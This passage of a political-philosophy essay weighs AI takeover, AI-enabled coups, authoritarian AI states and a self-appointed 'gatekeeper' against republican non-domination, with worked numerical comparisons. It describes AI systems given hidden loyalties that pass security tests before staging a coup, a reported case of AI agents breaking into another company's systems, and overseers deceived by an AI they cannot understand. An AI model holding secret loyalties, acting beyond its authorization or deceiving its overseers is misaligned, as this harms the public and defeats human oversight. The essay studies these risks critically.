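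Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan instead connect domination with unequal standing under a society's laws, norms and customs, and hold that these can dominate people directly. Gädeke accepts that individuals also dominate one another against this background, while Hasan denies that individuals as such ever do. On either view, impersonal economic pressure may not be enough for domination, because people could be outbid in an economy without anyone regarding them as inferior. Both theories better fit a later stage that Kulveit and colleagues imagine, in which institutions exclude human judgement as a source of error.

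Hasan thinks that power dominates only when someone regards it as legitimate, so slavery would have been "mere force" if nobody had ever seen it that way. This makes the comparison with a gatekeeper awkward, because a misaligned AI that conquered everyone but won no one's acceptance would not dominate them, although a slow decline in human standing might count as domination. The standard view is more useful for ranking dangers, as long as we remember how much harm can happen without domination.

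The risk that people will gradually lose influence also does little to support the case for a gatekeeper. A ban on dangerous projects would not stop ordinary businesses from replacing people with safe and obedient AI. To prevent that, the gatekeeper would have to control how everyone used AI as well as who developed it, which would make its power much more intrusive.

### The race and its winner

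An AI race might involve domination before anyone wins it. Republicans used to assume that domination requires one party to be stronger than the other. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt challenged this in 2018 with the example of two equally skilled gunslingers in a place without law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, whichever draws first can end all the other's choices, so Schmidt concludes that they dominate each other. His argument persuaded Lovett to stop requiring unequal power. Callum MacRae agrees that each gunslinger depends on the other's arbitrary will but denies that this is domination, because he thinks the complaint against slave owners and tyrants has always been about unequal status.

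Two AI developers would be in the gunslingers' position if each could disable the other's systems whenever it liked. On Schmidt's view, the gunslingers dominate each other. Suppose each does so at an intensity of 0.5, which makes a total of 1 domination-year each year. If one disarms the other and then dominates him at 0.9, the total falls to 0.9, so someone who wanted to minimize the sum would approve. On MacRae's view, there was no domination before the disarming, so the total rises from 0 to 0.9.

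Most people would be more like unarmed townspeople than duelists, and either gunslinger could shoot them. The rivalry might protect them a little, since each gunslinger has a reason to stop the other from taking over the town. Ending the race would remove that protection along with the danger of a shoot-out.

A race winner is a company, state or group whose lead in AI gives it lasting power over everyone else. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a very small group might use such a lead to seize a country, even an established democracy. An ordinary coup needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Advanced AI could make their cooperation unnecessary.

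Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider three ways this might happen:

- A head of government or a military commander replaces human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- The leaders of an AI project build secret loyalties into their systems. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had adopted them.
- A few senior people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development until they are strong enough to take over.

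A coup of this kind would first dominate the people of one country. To dominate the rest of the world, the winner would need a lead large enough to defeat or coerce other governments. These remaining limits are a reason to rate the intensity of the winner's domination below that of a misaligned AI. His rule could last a long time, since he could pass his loyal AI systems to a chosen successor and no army or civil service would be left to desert him.

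The dangers are also connected. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempted one would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it. If so, some of the probability assigned to a human winning the race should instead be assigned to a misaligned AI taking power.

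The same argument applies to a gatekeeper, which would also be a small group relying on AI to overpower everyone who resisted. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several parties and have outsiders check for hidden loyalties. A project preparing decisive action in secret could do neither, and its junior staff might be unable to tell whether they were taking part in a rescue or a coup.

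### An authoritarian state at home and abroad

Authoritarian rule already exists, so the question is how much worse AI could make it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the harshest governments have needed their subjects to produce wealth, pay taxes and staff the security forces. Those subjects can refuse orders, join a coup or stand aside during an uprising. A ruler who harms the population too badly also harms the families of his own soldiers.

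This dependence has sometimes led to greater freedom. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments that needed an educated population and some rule of law became democracies after about two generations. States that live on oil revenue, by contrast, can do without much taxation and use their income to keep the army and the elite loyal, so ordinary citizens have less influence over them.

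AI could put an authoritarian state in a similar position without oil. AI systems could supply most of its income and replace many of its police, censors and soldiers. They could watch far more people than human informers can, and predict a protest and break it up before it grew. If the ruler kept control of these systems, they would not build their own following, as an ambitious general might. Subjects would then lose the checks on the ruler that remain even without a vote, so their domination could approach 1 and last for generations.

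Foreign peoples, like the inhabitants of a colony, would have no standing in the state's courts or party, but many would still have their own governments and armies. How far the state dominated them would depend on whether it could defeat those armies, cut off AI services they relied on or disable their infrastructure. A state with a modest lead might dominate its neighbours but hardly affect people on another continent.

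An average intensity for the whole world can hide this difference. Suppose the state rules a fifth of humanity at an intensity of 1. If it dominates everybody else at 0.75, the world average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. If it dominates them at only 0.2, the average is 0.36. An average of 0.8 therefore describes something close to a world empire, so it fits only a state with an overwhelming lead in AI.

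Competition could also make free countries less free. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments that rely on people for defence and administration may fall behind governments that automate. They may therefore feel they have to automate too. A democracy might defend itself from a foreign dictator by building a security system that its own citizens could not resist.

### The four powers side by side

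The table compares a gatekeeper that has succeeded with a version of each danger severe enough to be a reason for acting.

| | Misaligned AI | Race winner | Authoritarian state | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | The AI itself | A few people leading a company, army or government | A ruler or ruling party | The actor that took decisive action |
| Whom it reaches | Everyone | One country at first, perhaps everyone later | Its subjects fully, foreigners to varying degrees | Everyone, including governments |
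| Choices exposed | All | Most of those a government can affect | Nearly all for its subjects | AI development, and other choices exposed by monitoring and force |
| Surviving checks | Probably none | Foreign governments, perhaps some staff | Foreign governments | Staff and suppliers, and any limits that outsiders can enforce |
| Duration | No natural end | Could outlast its founders | Could last for generations | Until it gives up power or loses it |
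| Likelihood | Disputed | Depends on one party gaining a very large lead | Such states exist, but their future reach is uncertain | Certain once decisive action has succeeded |

The gatekeeper closely resembles a race winner, since both have beaten every rival and can stop new ones. The gatekeeper's limited purpose, which its supporters would cite, justifies rating its domination as less intense only to the extent that something outside its own will confines it to controlling AI.

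Recent evidence does not establish how likely the three dangers are. OpenAI reported that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems in July 2026, which is evidence that AI systems can take unauthorized action but not that one could dominate people. In the commercial race, several companies were still competing at the frontier in late 2026. This suggests that none had yet gained a lasting lead, but close competition also gives each of them a reason to hurry. No one has yet seen an authoritarian state that does not depend on its people.

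### The worked comparison

The numbers in the following example are stipulated to show how the conclusion depends on the assumptions, and are not estimates. The example follows an average person, so the size of the world's population makes no difference. It covers 100 years, which might include the lives of people who come after her. It assumes that, without a gatekeeper, exactly one of four outcomes begins at once and lasts the whole century. It leaves out a coordinated slowdown of AI development, which might be better than any of them.

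| Outcome without a gatekeeper | Probability | Intensity | Expected domination-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| Race winner | 0.15 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Authoritarian state | 0.10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| None of these | 0.65 | 0.05 | 3.25 |
| Total | 1 | | 30.25 |

The last column is the probability times the intensity times 100 years. The intensity in the fourth row is 0.05 rather than zero because employers, officials and others would still have some uncontrolled power in a world that avoided all three dangers.

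Suppose decisive action succeeds and the gatekeeper dominates everyone at an intensity of 0.5. If it rules for the whole century, the total is 50 domination-years per person. If it gives up power after ten years and the dangers have passed by then, the intensity falls to 0.05 for the remaining 90 years, and the total is 10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.05 = 9.5.

A permanent gatekeeper is thus much worse than taking the risk, and a temporary one is much better. If q is the probability that the gatekeeper gives up power after ten years, and otherwise it stays for the century, the two courses are equally good when

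9.5q + 50(1 − q) = 30.25

This gives q = 19.75 ÷ 40.5, or about 0.49. Someone who wants only to minimize domination should favour decisive action if the gatekeeper is more than about 49 per cent likely to hand over power, and oppose it otherwise.

The gatekeeper's domination is certain, and when it is permanent it outweighs a 35 per cent chance of something worse, so a risk of that size does not favour taking control. The length of the period has little effect, since the required probability would still be about 44 per cent over a thousand years. The date of the handover matters more. Even a certain handover would have to come within about 56 years for decisive action to produce the lower total.

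The next table changes one assumption at a time. Costs are in domination-years per person.

| Assumption | Without a gatekeeper | Permanent gatekeeper | Handover after ten years | Chance of handover needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 30.25 | 50 | 9.5 | 49% |
| The misaligned AI kills everyone, and death counts as zero domination | 20.25 | 50 | 9.5 | 73% |
| The misaligned AI kills everyone, and death counts as total loss | 30.25 | 50 | 9.5 | 49% |
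| The three dangers are half as likely | 17.6 | 50 | 9.5 | 80% |
| The authoritarian state has little power over foreigners | 25.85 | 50 | 9.5 | 60% |
| The gatekeeper's own AI takes over in one case out of ten | 30.25 | 55 | 18.55 | 68% |
| The dangers return after the handover | 30.25 | 50 | 32.2 | Even 100% is too low |
| The gatekeeper's intensity is 0.3 | 30.25 | 30 | 7.5 | None |

The result depends on how deaths are counted. If the misaligned AI kills everyone and the dead count as free of domination, the figure in its row falls from 10 to 0, and the gatekeeper must be 73 per cent likely to hand over power. Decisive action is then harder to justify because the AI is deadlier, which is the extinction problem again. Counting each year lost to death as one full domination-year brings the required likelihood back to 49 per cent, and counting it as two lowers it to 24 per cent.

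Changing the probabilities has an equally large effect. If all three dangers are half as likely, the gatekeeper has to be 80 per cent likely to give up power. If they are twice as likely, the total without a gatekeeper is 55.5, and even a permanent gatekeeper would be better. Two people could therefore agree on every republican principle and every assumption about the gatekeeper, yet reach opposite conclusions because one is more frightened of AI. The person deciding whether to act is likely to be among the more frightened, since others would have less reason to prepare to act.

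The authoritarian state contributes 8 domination-years only because the basic example assigns it an average intensity of 0.8 across the world. If the intensity is instead 1 for a fifth of humanity and 0.2 for the rest, the state contributes 3.6, and the required chance of a handover rises to 60 per cent. Someone who justifies a gatekeeper by a dictatorship's treatment of its own citizens therefore has to show that AI would let the dictatorship treat foreigners nearly as badly.

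The basic example also assumes, generously to the gatekeeper, that decisive action completely removes the danger of a misaligned AI. Stopping every rival would probably require a very capable AI, which the gatekeeper might fail to control. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this AI takes over at once and dominates everyone for the century. A handover must then be 68 per cent likely in the remaining cases. The gatekeeper would have created a danger as probable as the one it set out to remove, though it would still have stopped the race winner and the dictator.

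Decisive action does worst if the dangers return when the gatekeeper leaves. The gatekeeper's rule then contributes 5 domination-years over the first ten years, and the returning dangers contribute 90 × 0.3025 = 27.2 over the rest, for a total of about 32.2. This is more than the 30.25 expected without a gatekeeper, even if a handover is certain, because the gatekeeper has replaced ten years of risk at an expected intensity of about 0.3 with ten years of its own rule at 0.5, and changed nothing afterwards. Delay can still be valuable if people use it to make AI safer or to build institutions that can control it. A gatekeeper that intends to leave therefore has to explain what will be different when it does, and it has a reason to stay if nothing will be different.

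### Whether outsiders could hold a gatekeeper to 0.3

At an intensity of 0.3, a permanent gatekeeper results in 30 domination-years, compared with the 30.25 expected without one. This is the only row of the table in which the gatekeeper never has to leave. The difference is three months of complete domination per person over a century, and a small change in the probabilities would reverse it. If the probability of a misaligned AI were 9 per cent instead of 10, and the probability of avoiding all the dangers rose to match, the total without a gatekeeper would be 29.3.

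The more important doubt is whether 0.3 is possible. The gatekeeper's good behaviour does not lower the figure, so reaching 0.3 requires that somebody else be able to stop the gatekeeper from using its power for anything besides controlling AI.

Keeping the gatekeeper within its remit is difficult because it must be able to stop all rivals, including governments. A group of governments that could reliably restrain it might also be able to protect a forbidden AI project of their own, while a group too weak to resist it could not enforce the limits. A defender of decisive action therefore needs a gatekeeper that can defeat any government in a dispute about AI, but not in a dispute about anything else.

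Such an actor is conceivable if its power comes from something specific. Suppose every dangerous project needed chips from one supplier, and the gatekeeper could do nothing except disable those chips when they were used for very large training runs. An intensity of 0.3 or less might then be realistic. But this works only while every rival depends on those chips. A government that made its own could go ahead, and the gatekeeper would have to let it or acquire the means to use force.

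A rule requiring the gatekeeper to listen to objections would not reduce its power if it could go ahead regardless. Rost discusses a European Union procedure that lets national parliaments object that a proposed law should be left to the member states. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, enough to make the European Commission review it. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because member governments didn't support it, not because the parliaments were right. It could lawfully have kept the proposal.

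Having several overseers helps only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose three bodies each have a 50 per cent chance of stopping an abuse. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one stops it is 87.5 per cent. If they all rely on the same information from the gatekeeper and are deceived together, the chance is still 50 per cent. The second case is more likely if the gatekeeper owes its position to AI systems that its overseers cannot understand. Rost thinks careful institutional design might keep a superintelligent authority within a limited field, but would not solve the problem of domination if the gap in ability is permanent.

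The limits would also have to exist before decisive action, because afterwards nobody could force the gatekeeper to accept them. Governments might, for example, hold some of the keys to its equipment, station their own engineers at its facilities and keep AI systems good enough to check what it told them. A project acting alone and in secret could not arrange these limits, so the intensity of its domination would probably be closer to 0.5 than to 0.3. At 0.5, the case for decisive action depends on how likely the gatekeeper is to give up power.

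## Whether the goal permits an actor to appoint itself

If the case for decisive action depends on how likely the gatekeeper is to give up power, it matters who estimates that likelihood, and in practice the candidate would. Suppose a laboratory thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of handing over power after ten years. In the basic example, taking control then leaves 0.6 × 9.5 + 0.4 × 50 = 25.7 domination-years per person, compared with 30.25 if it does nothing, so it takes control. If the true chance is 40 per cent, taking control leaves 33.8. The laboratory has made things worse because it misjudged its own future conduct by twenty percentage points and nobody else could correct it.

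Even a correct estimate would not give the laboratory authority over anyone. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls inferring a right to rule from knowing better the "expert/boss fallacy". On the goal reading, however, a lack of authority counts against an act only if it leads to more domination. A republican who accepts that reading must find a reason against self-appointment in the goal itself.

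### Soares on acting without authority

In the forum post *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, posting as So8res, replies to people who ask whether a few individuals should have so much control over the future. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, he thinks the job of preventing catastrophe falls to whoever can do it. He also expects design by committee to go badly, judging by how committee-driven institutions work today.

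Soares nevertheless considers it morally imperative that a small group not decide directly how the future goes. He wants the actor to end the immediate danger without making lasting decisions about the future, then pass those decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. He points out that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent, and that the same would be true of any modern society.

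He gives several reasons to expect it to comply. A team able to align a powerful AI would have shown unusual competence and good sense, which he thinks tend to go with a willingness to give up control. On reflection, most people would also rather leave room for moral growth than lock in their present views. And as far as he knows, all serious alignment researchers are trying to avoid imposing their own values on the future.

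If Soares is right, a handover is more likely, and the worked comparison depends more on that probability than on any other number. But his evidence is thin, because the researchers he describes had never held power of this kind, and executives or officials might make the decision instead. Skill at aligning an AI is also poor evidence that someone will let other people overrule them.

His proposal is mainly meant to stop one group from imposing its values permanently, but republicans also care who is in control in the meantime. An actor that avoids imposing its own values is restraining itself, as a kindly master does. It would still choose the process that takes over from it and decide when the danger had passed.

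### Critch on the harm of intending to act

Earlier the same year, Critch (2022) argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that a laboratory does harm merely by planning to shut down all its rivals, whether by hacking into their computers, destroying their hardware, running media campaigns to get them closed by legal means, or threatening them until they stop.

Such a laboratory would need staff who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the team grew, its members would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they obtained a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. People who left would tell other companies about the plan, and those companies would fear for their safety, race harder and take more risks. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal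 processes*, Critch adds that the head of such a laboratory would have reason to fear its staff. An employee willing to violate other people's boundaries for the greater good might walk out with the AI on a thumb drive and use it to pursue a different idea of the greater good.

Critch offers no data for these predictions about how people would behave, and he thought that the leading laboratories of 2022 had no such plans. The predictions are still plausible, and they matter on the goal reading because a more desperate race makes it more likely that a misaligned AI or a race winner will emerge before anyone has taken decisive action.

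Critch also thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act is invalid. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that some project probably will if the world lets them all continue. But he thinks it does not follow that the first laboratory to build a safe AGI should destroy everyone else's hardware. Well before building one, the laboratory could show its systems' surprising abilities to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and these people could help regulate the technology.

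One reader replied that supporters of a pivotal act are more pessimistic about convincing global institutions, rather than committing a fallacy, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. This reply is fair, and it makes the dispute largely about what institutions will do. Events have since moved somewhat in Critch's direction. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that in September 2026 AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions, so far without success, to impose restraint on the whole field, because they increasingly doubted that they could safely slow the race on their own.

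In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch imagines an alternative in which several states and companies separately build parts of an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with devices that disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in reply who would monitor every computer, what would happen to countries that refused, and who would control the enforcers. Republicans should ask the same questions, since a group organised to act together can dominate people just as a single actor can. Dividing the work reduces domination only if the participants can really refuse to take part and people outside the group can challenge what it does.

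### A rule derived from the goal

*Restrictive consequentialism* (Pettit and Brennan, 1986) argues that it can be sensible to evaluate options by their probable value but irrational to choose them that way. For example, a judge who wants as few wrongful convictions as possible may do better by always following the rules of evidence than by asking in each trial whether breaking them would help. *The Consequentialist Can Recognise Rights* (Pettit, 1988) extends this approach to rights. A right gives people little security if others reconsider it whenever their calculations change, so someone who cares about that security has reason to respect the right without recalculating.

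Saunders reaches a similar view in *Principles for the AGI race* by considering the Manhattan Project. People could plausibly justify both joining it and later using the bomb on Japan as lesser horrors that would prevent greater ones. He recommends that people in the AI race follow principles that would limit the damage if they turned out to be wrong, including about whether they needed to race at all.

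The republican argument for a firm rule against self-appointment is about power as well as error. Suppose developers accept a norm that any of them may take control if it honestly concludes that this would reduce total domination. Everyone else would then depend on the will of any developer able to take control, even before it decided to act. A firm rule could remove this dependence, so someone who wants to minimize domination has a reason to support one.

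However, a rule that a developer merely adopts for itself does not achieve this, because the developer can abandon it. Other people have to be able to enforce the rule. Engineers might refuse to work on a takeover, developers might build AI systems that refuse too, and governments might inspect laboratories and punish preparations. Pettit and Brennan's idea explains why a developer that cares about results should accept these controls, but only the controls reduce domination, so a developer that says it has renounced decisive action and then keeps inspectors out has changed very little.

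Disagreement about values gives another reason for the rule. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses who should decide which norms AI systems follow. People who knew for certain which norms were correct could justify imposing them by showing that they were correct. Reasonable people disagree, so that justification is unavailable, and supporters of democratic methods try to provide a political one by giving everyone affected a say. A candidate gatekeeper has the same difficulty. In the worked comparison, the chance of a handover needed to justify decisive action was 73 per cent if a year lost to death counted as no domination and 24 per cent if it counted as two years of domination. A developer that acts on one of these figures has settled a disputed moral question for everybody. Its own confidence doesn't justify doing so,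 and consulting people might not be enough either, because Steingrüber and Baum doubt that democratic methods always provide the missing justification.

### Two replies to the rule

A defender of decisive action might reply that rules are for recurring situations, and this act would happen only once. The same point weakened Braithwaite and Pettit's 1990 argument from assured security, but it is less damaging here because much of the harm comes before the act. Although only one developer can succeed, every developer that comes close has to decide whether to try, and each can regard its situation as unique. If the rule does not apply to unique situations, it applies to none of them. People are then exposed to the judgement of each developer that becomes capable of acting, and the developers have the reasons to race that Critch describes.

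The reply is stronger against the rule at the last moment. If a developer already has the means to take control, its plans have frightened nobody because nobody knew of them, and it is right that disaster is close, then breaking the rule would leave less domination than keeping it. Someone who supports the rule only because of its results cannot deny this. But they can argue that almost every developer who believes it is in this situation will be wrong, so institutions should make it impossible for a developer to act alone.

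The second reply is that a sensible rule, like most rules, has an exception for emergencies. The philosopher Brad Hooker defends rule-consequentialism, the view that the right rules are those whose general acceptance would have the best results. He includes a rule to prevent disaster even when this means breaking other rules. But if the developer decides for itself when there is an emergency, the exception covers every case the rule is meant to prevent, because nobody would consider taking over AI development except in what they believed was an emergency.

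The exception can work if someone other than the actor using it decides when it applies. Critch accepts that humanity should have the means to disable hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building AGI unsafely. He objects to AGI developers planning to build those means themselves. His position allows emergency action, but not by the developers, who have the most to gain.

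Defenders of acting alone doubt that there would be time to consult anyone. Commenting on Soares's post, Rob Bensinger, who helped edit it, expects that humans will no longer be able to keep up perhaps one year, and at most about five, after an AI can match the best human scientists. He thinks this is far too little time for a consensus that takes decades to build. Haydn Belfield replies that arms control has often been quicker. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968 and countries signed it in 1972, and New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty, took about two years. Negotiations of that length would not help a developer with only a week's warning, but the developer could have arranged years earlier for several outside parties to be ready to judge an emergency within a day. If it did not, it is partly responsible for having nobody to consult.

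### Five actors and the chance of a mistake

In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning actors can each take an action that affects everyone, only one of them has to decide to act for it to happen. The most optimistic actor therefore makes the decision, and is more likely than the others to have overestimated the benefits.

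Suppose that five developers could take control, that doing so would be harmful, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that none makes the mistake is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41 per cent.

Allowing nobody to act would prevent this, but it would also prevent a beneficial takeover. In the next table, each developer is also assumed to have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial one.

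| Rule | Chance that a harmful takeover goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial takeover goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may act | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |
| Nobody may act | 0% | 0% |

Requiring three actors to agree prevents nearly all the harmful takeovers and permits nearly all the beneficial ones. The danger of error is therefore a much better argument for making an actor seek agreement than for an absolute ban. An actor that needs this agreement is appointed by other people rather than by itself.

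These figures depend heavily on the developers making their errors independently. Steingrüber and Baum make this point about Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of reasonably competent voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. The theorem requires the voters to judge independently, and in real life they almost never do. If all five developers always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful takeover would be 10 per cent whether one could act alone or three had to agree. If they shared their errors half the time and were independent otherwise, it would be about 25 per cent when one could act alone and 5 per cent when three had to agree.

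AI developers hire from the same pool and read the same research, so they are likely to share many errors. This weakens the unilateralist's curse, but it also makes their agreement less reassuring. They also have a stake in the decision, since four of the five would lose their projects if the fifth took control. The people who must agree should therefore include many who do not develop AI, especially since most of the people the gatekeeper would rule are outside the industry.

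An actor can also learn from what others have decided. Suppose it initially gives a takeover a 20 per cent chance of being beneficial, then examines the evidence and concludes in favour. With the error rates above, it should raise the chance to about 69 per cent. If a second developer has independently examined the same option and rejected it, the two verdicts cancel and the chance returns to 20 per cent. This does not apply if the others have never considered the matter or lack important information, but the actor could then learn a good deal by telling them what it knows and asking for their judgement.

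### The least dominating feasible option

The worked comparison was between a gatekeeper and what would happen if nobody took control or coordinated a slowdown. But the goal is to leave as little domination as possible, so the gatekeeper must also be compared with other alternatives. If developers and governments could avert the danger together and leave less domination than a gatekeeper would, then on the goal reading a gatekeeper is impermissible, even if its rule would be better than disaster.

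Rost applies a similar test to any proposal to move authority upwards. Its supporters must show that institutions at lower levels cannot do the job, the new authority's scope must be in proportion to that incapacity, and something must stop the scope from growing. As with the powers of parents, each power would need its own justification. If governments could agree to inspect data centres but not to punish violations, their failure might justify a new authority over punishment, but not over inspection.

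Suppose that a coordinated slowdown, if it succeeded, would leave everyone dominated at an intensity of 0.1 for the century, or 10 domination-years per person. This allows for ordinary domination by employers and officials and for some intrusive inspections. If coordination failed, people would face the original dangers and expect 30.25. The laboratory with a 60 per cent chance of handing over power offers 25.7. Attempting coordination is better if its chance of success, c, satisfies

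10c + 30.25(1 − c) < 25.7

which holds when c is above about 22 per cent. If the laboratory were 90 per cent likely to hand over power, its total would be 13.55 and coordination would need a chance of about 82 per cent. A necessity test is therefore much easier for a trustworthy gatekeeper to pass, provided someone other than the gatekeeper can establish that it is trustworthy.

These figures assume that an actor must choose one course or the other. Often it could try coordination first and take control only if that failed, which is better than acting at once unless waiting is too risky. If the laboratory with a 60 per cent chance of a handover had an even chance of losing the opportunity to take control during negotiations, it should still try coordination first as long as coordination had more than about a 13 per cent chance of success.

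However, if Critch is right about how others react, keeping decisive action in reserve makes coordination less likely. Suppose coordination has a 40 per cent chance of success when nobody is preparing to act alone, but only 20 per cent when the laboratory is, because rivals and governments stop trusting it. If the laboratory prepares, and acts when coordination fails, the expected total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 25.7 = 22.56. If it never prepares, the total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30.25 = 22.15. The laboratory therefore does slightly better by giving up the option, even though acting would reduce domination once coordination had failed.

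An actor also must not count its own refusal to cooperate as proof that cooperation is infeasible. The leading developer is the one most able to wreck an agreement by staying out. If its refusal is the only thing preventing everyone from slowing down, the least dominating option is for the developer to change its mind.

### Coordinated restraint in 2026

By early October 2026 there were several attempts at coordination that a would-be gatekeeper would have to show were inadequate.

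Some were public appeals. A July letter was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat.

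Letters and essays bind nobody, though they can make it easier for others to agree. The evaluators could do more, because outsiders would learn what a company was building before it was finished. But admitting evaluators does not limit how far or how fast a company may go. The case for acting alone would be defeated only if every leading developer admitted them, they could halt dangerous work or alert somebody who could, and the companies kept to a common limit even when one of them saw a chance to get ahead.

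On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press described it as an agreement under which the companies would police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Gizmodo reported that Trump named Jay Clayton on 4 October to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

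The accord would be an alternative to a gatekeeper if the auditors were independent, companies faced penalties for ignoring them, and the accord covered every developer capable of building a dangerous system. Legislation could meet the first two conditions within the United States. But giving one official discretion over all AI projects would create a gatekeeper inside the government unless courts and Congress could overrule him.

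No American arrangement can restrain Chinese developers. In late September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the subject, with the next exchange due by November. In a 2022 comment on Soares's post, Belfield compared the state of AI diplomacy to early 1962 in the nuclear age, before the Cuban missile crisis, the 1963 hotline agreement and the first treaties limiting nuclear arsenals. By that comparison, the new channel most resembles the hotline. It may keep an accident from turning into a conflict, but it does not restrict what either country builds. The nuclear treaty that limited what each side could build came nine years after the hotline.

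To remove the need for decisive action, the two governments would have to agree on which training runs to forbid, let each other verify compliance, and prevent developers from moving forbidden work to other countries. The last condition raises the republican worry again, because two governments that together decided what everyone else could build would dominate other countries, even if each kept the other in check. Those countries would need a say in setting the limits and a way to contest decisions made against them.

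All these arrangements were weak in early October, but most were only weeks old, and their weakness does not show that nobody could strengthen them in time. They also would not have to be certain to work, since a 22 per cent chance of successful coordination was enough when the alternative was the laboratory with a 60 per cent chance of giving up power. A developer that thought the true chance of coordination was lower would presumably have evidence about how close the danger was. It would have to show that evidence to the evaluators, auditors and negotiators, or explain why it could not, before it could claim that acting alone was necessary.

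## Temporary emergency power in republican thought

A developer that believes it has no time to consult anyone could point out that republicans have often trusted one person to deal with an emergency. The Roman Republic did so for three centuries by appointing dictators, and both Machiavelli and Rousseau defended the practice. Machiavelli also defended a more dangerous figure, the founder who takes power by force where no republic exists yet. Neither these writers nor the historians of Rome discussed below were writing about AI, so applying their conditions to a gatekeeper is an extrapolation.

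### The Roman dictatorship

Two consuls normally headed the Roman Republic. They served for one year and each could veto the other, which kept either from becoming a king but could paralyse the state in a crisis. The Romans could therefore place a dictator above both consuls. The Senate usually called for the appointment, and one of the consuls made it. The dictator received a particular task, such as repelling an invasion, ending civil unrest or holding elections while the consuls were away at war, and he could carry it out without consulting anyone. By custom he served for at most six months and had to resign earlier if he finished the task.

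The ordinary offices continued to function under a dictator. The consuls stayed in office but took orders from him, and he needed the Senate's permission to draw public money. The tribunes, whom the common people elected to protect them, seem to have kept some power to obstruct him. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius became dictator to hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall, but began raising troops for a war he wanted to lead. The tribunes made him resign before he could go to war, and one of them prosecuted him the following year.

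In *Roman Dictatorship*, Van den Berge counts 88 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC. If each had lasted six months, Romans would have spent 44 years under dictators, or about one year in seven. At the intensity of 0.5 assumed for the gatekeeper in the worked comparison, those 44 years amount to 22 domination-years over three centuries, whereas a permanent gatekeeper would impose 50 domination-years in one century.

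What kept dictators within their limits is less clear. Van den Berge follows the legal historian Marc de Wilde in arguing that the restraints were mostly informal rather than legal. The historian Mark Wilson reaches a compatible view in *Dictator* (2021). He doubts that the six-month limit was ever a standing rule, because some dictators stayed longer, but he finds that they reliably gave up power when their task was done. In 66 cases, only one dictator tried to stay beyond his mandate. Wilson argues that dictators gave up power because each stood alone before the whole community and, until the first century BC, had no army loyal to him personally.

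The evidence for the earliest dictators is poor. Livy, the main source, wrote centuries later and wanted to give examples of good and bad conduct, so he may have made the dictators more obedient than they were. But if Wilson is right about why they obeyed, copying the rules of the dictatorship would do little to restrain a ruler who did not depend on other people as the dictators did.

### Machiavelli's and Rousseau's conditions

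Some writers blamed the dictatorship for Rome's later tyranny because Julius Caesar ruled as dictator. Machiavelli disagrees in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic* (*Discourses on Livy* I.34). He replies that Caesar would have used another title, because "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces". He argues that dictators did only good as long as they came to power through public procedures and not on their own authority. They could punish without appeal, but they could not take authority from the Senate or the people, or replace the city's institutions.

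Machiavelli thinks every republic needs an office with temporary emergency power because republics' usual procedures are slow. Without one, a republic in sudden danger must either keep its laws and perish or break them to survive. If it breaks them for a good purpose, people get used to breaking the laws and later do so for bad purposes.

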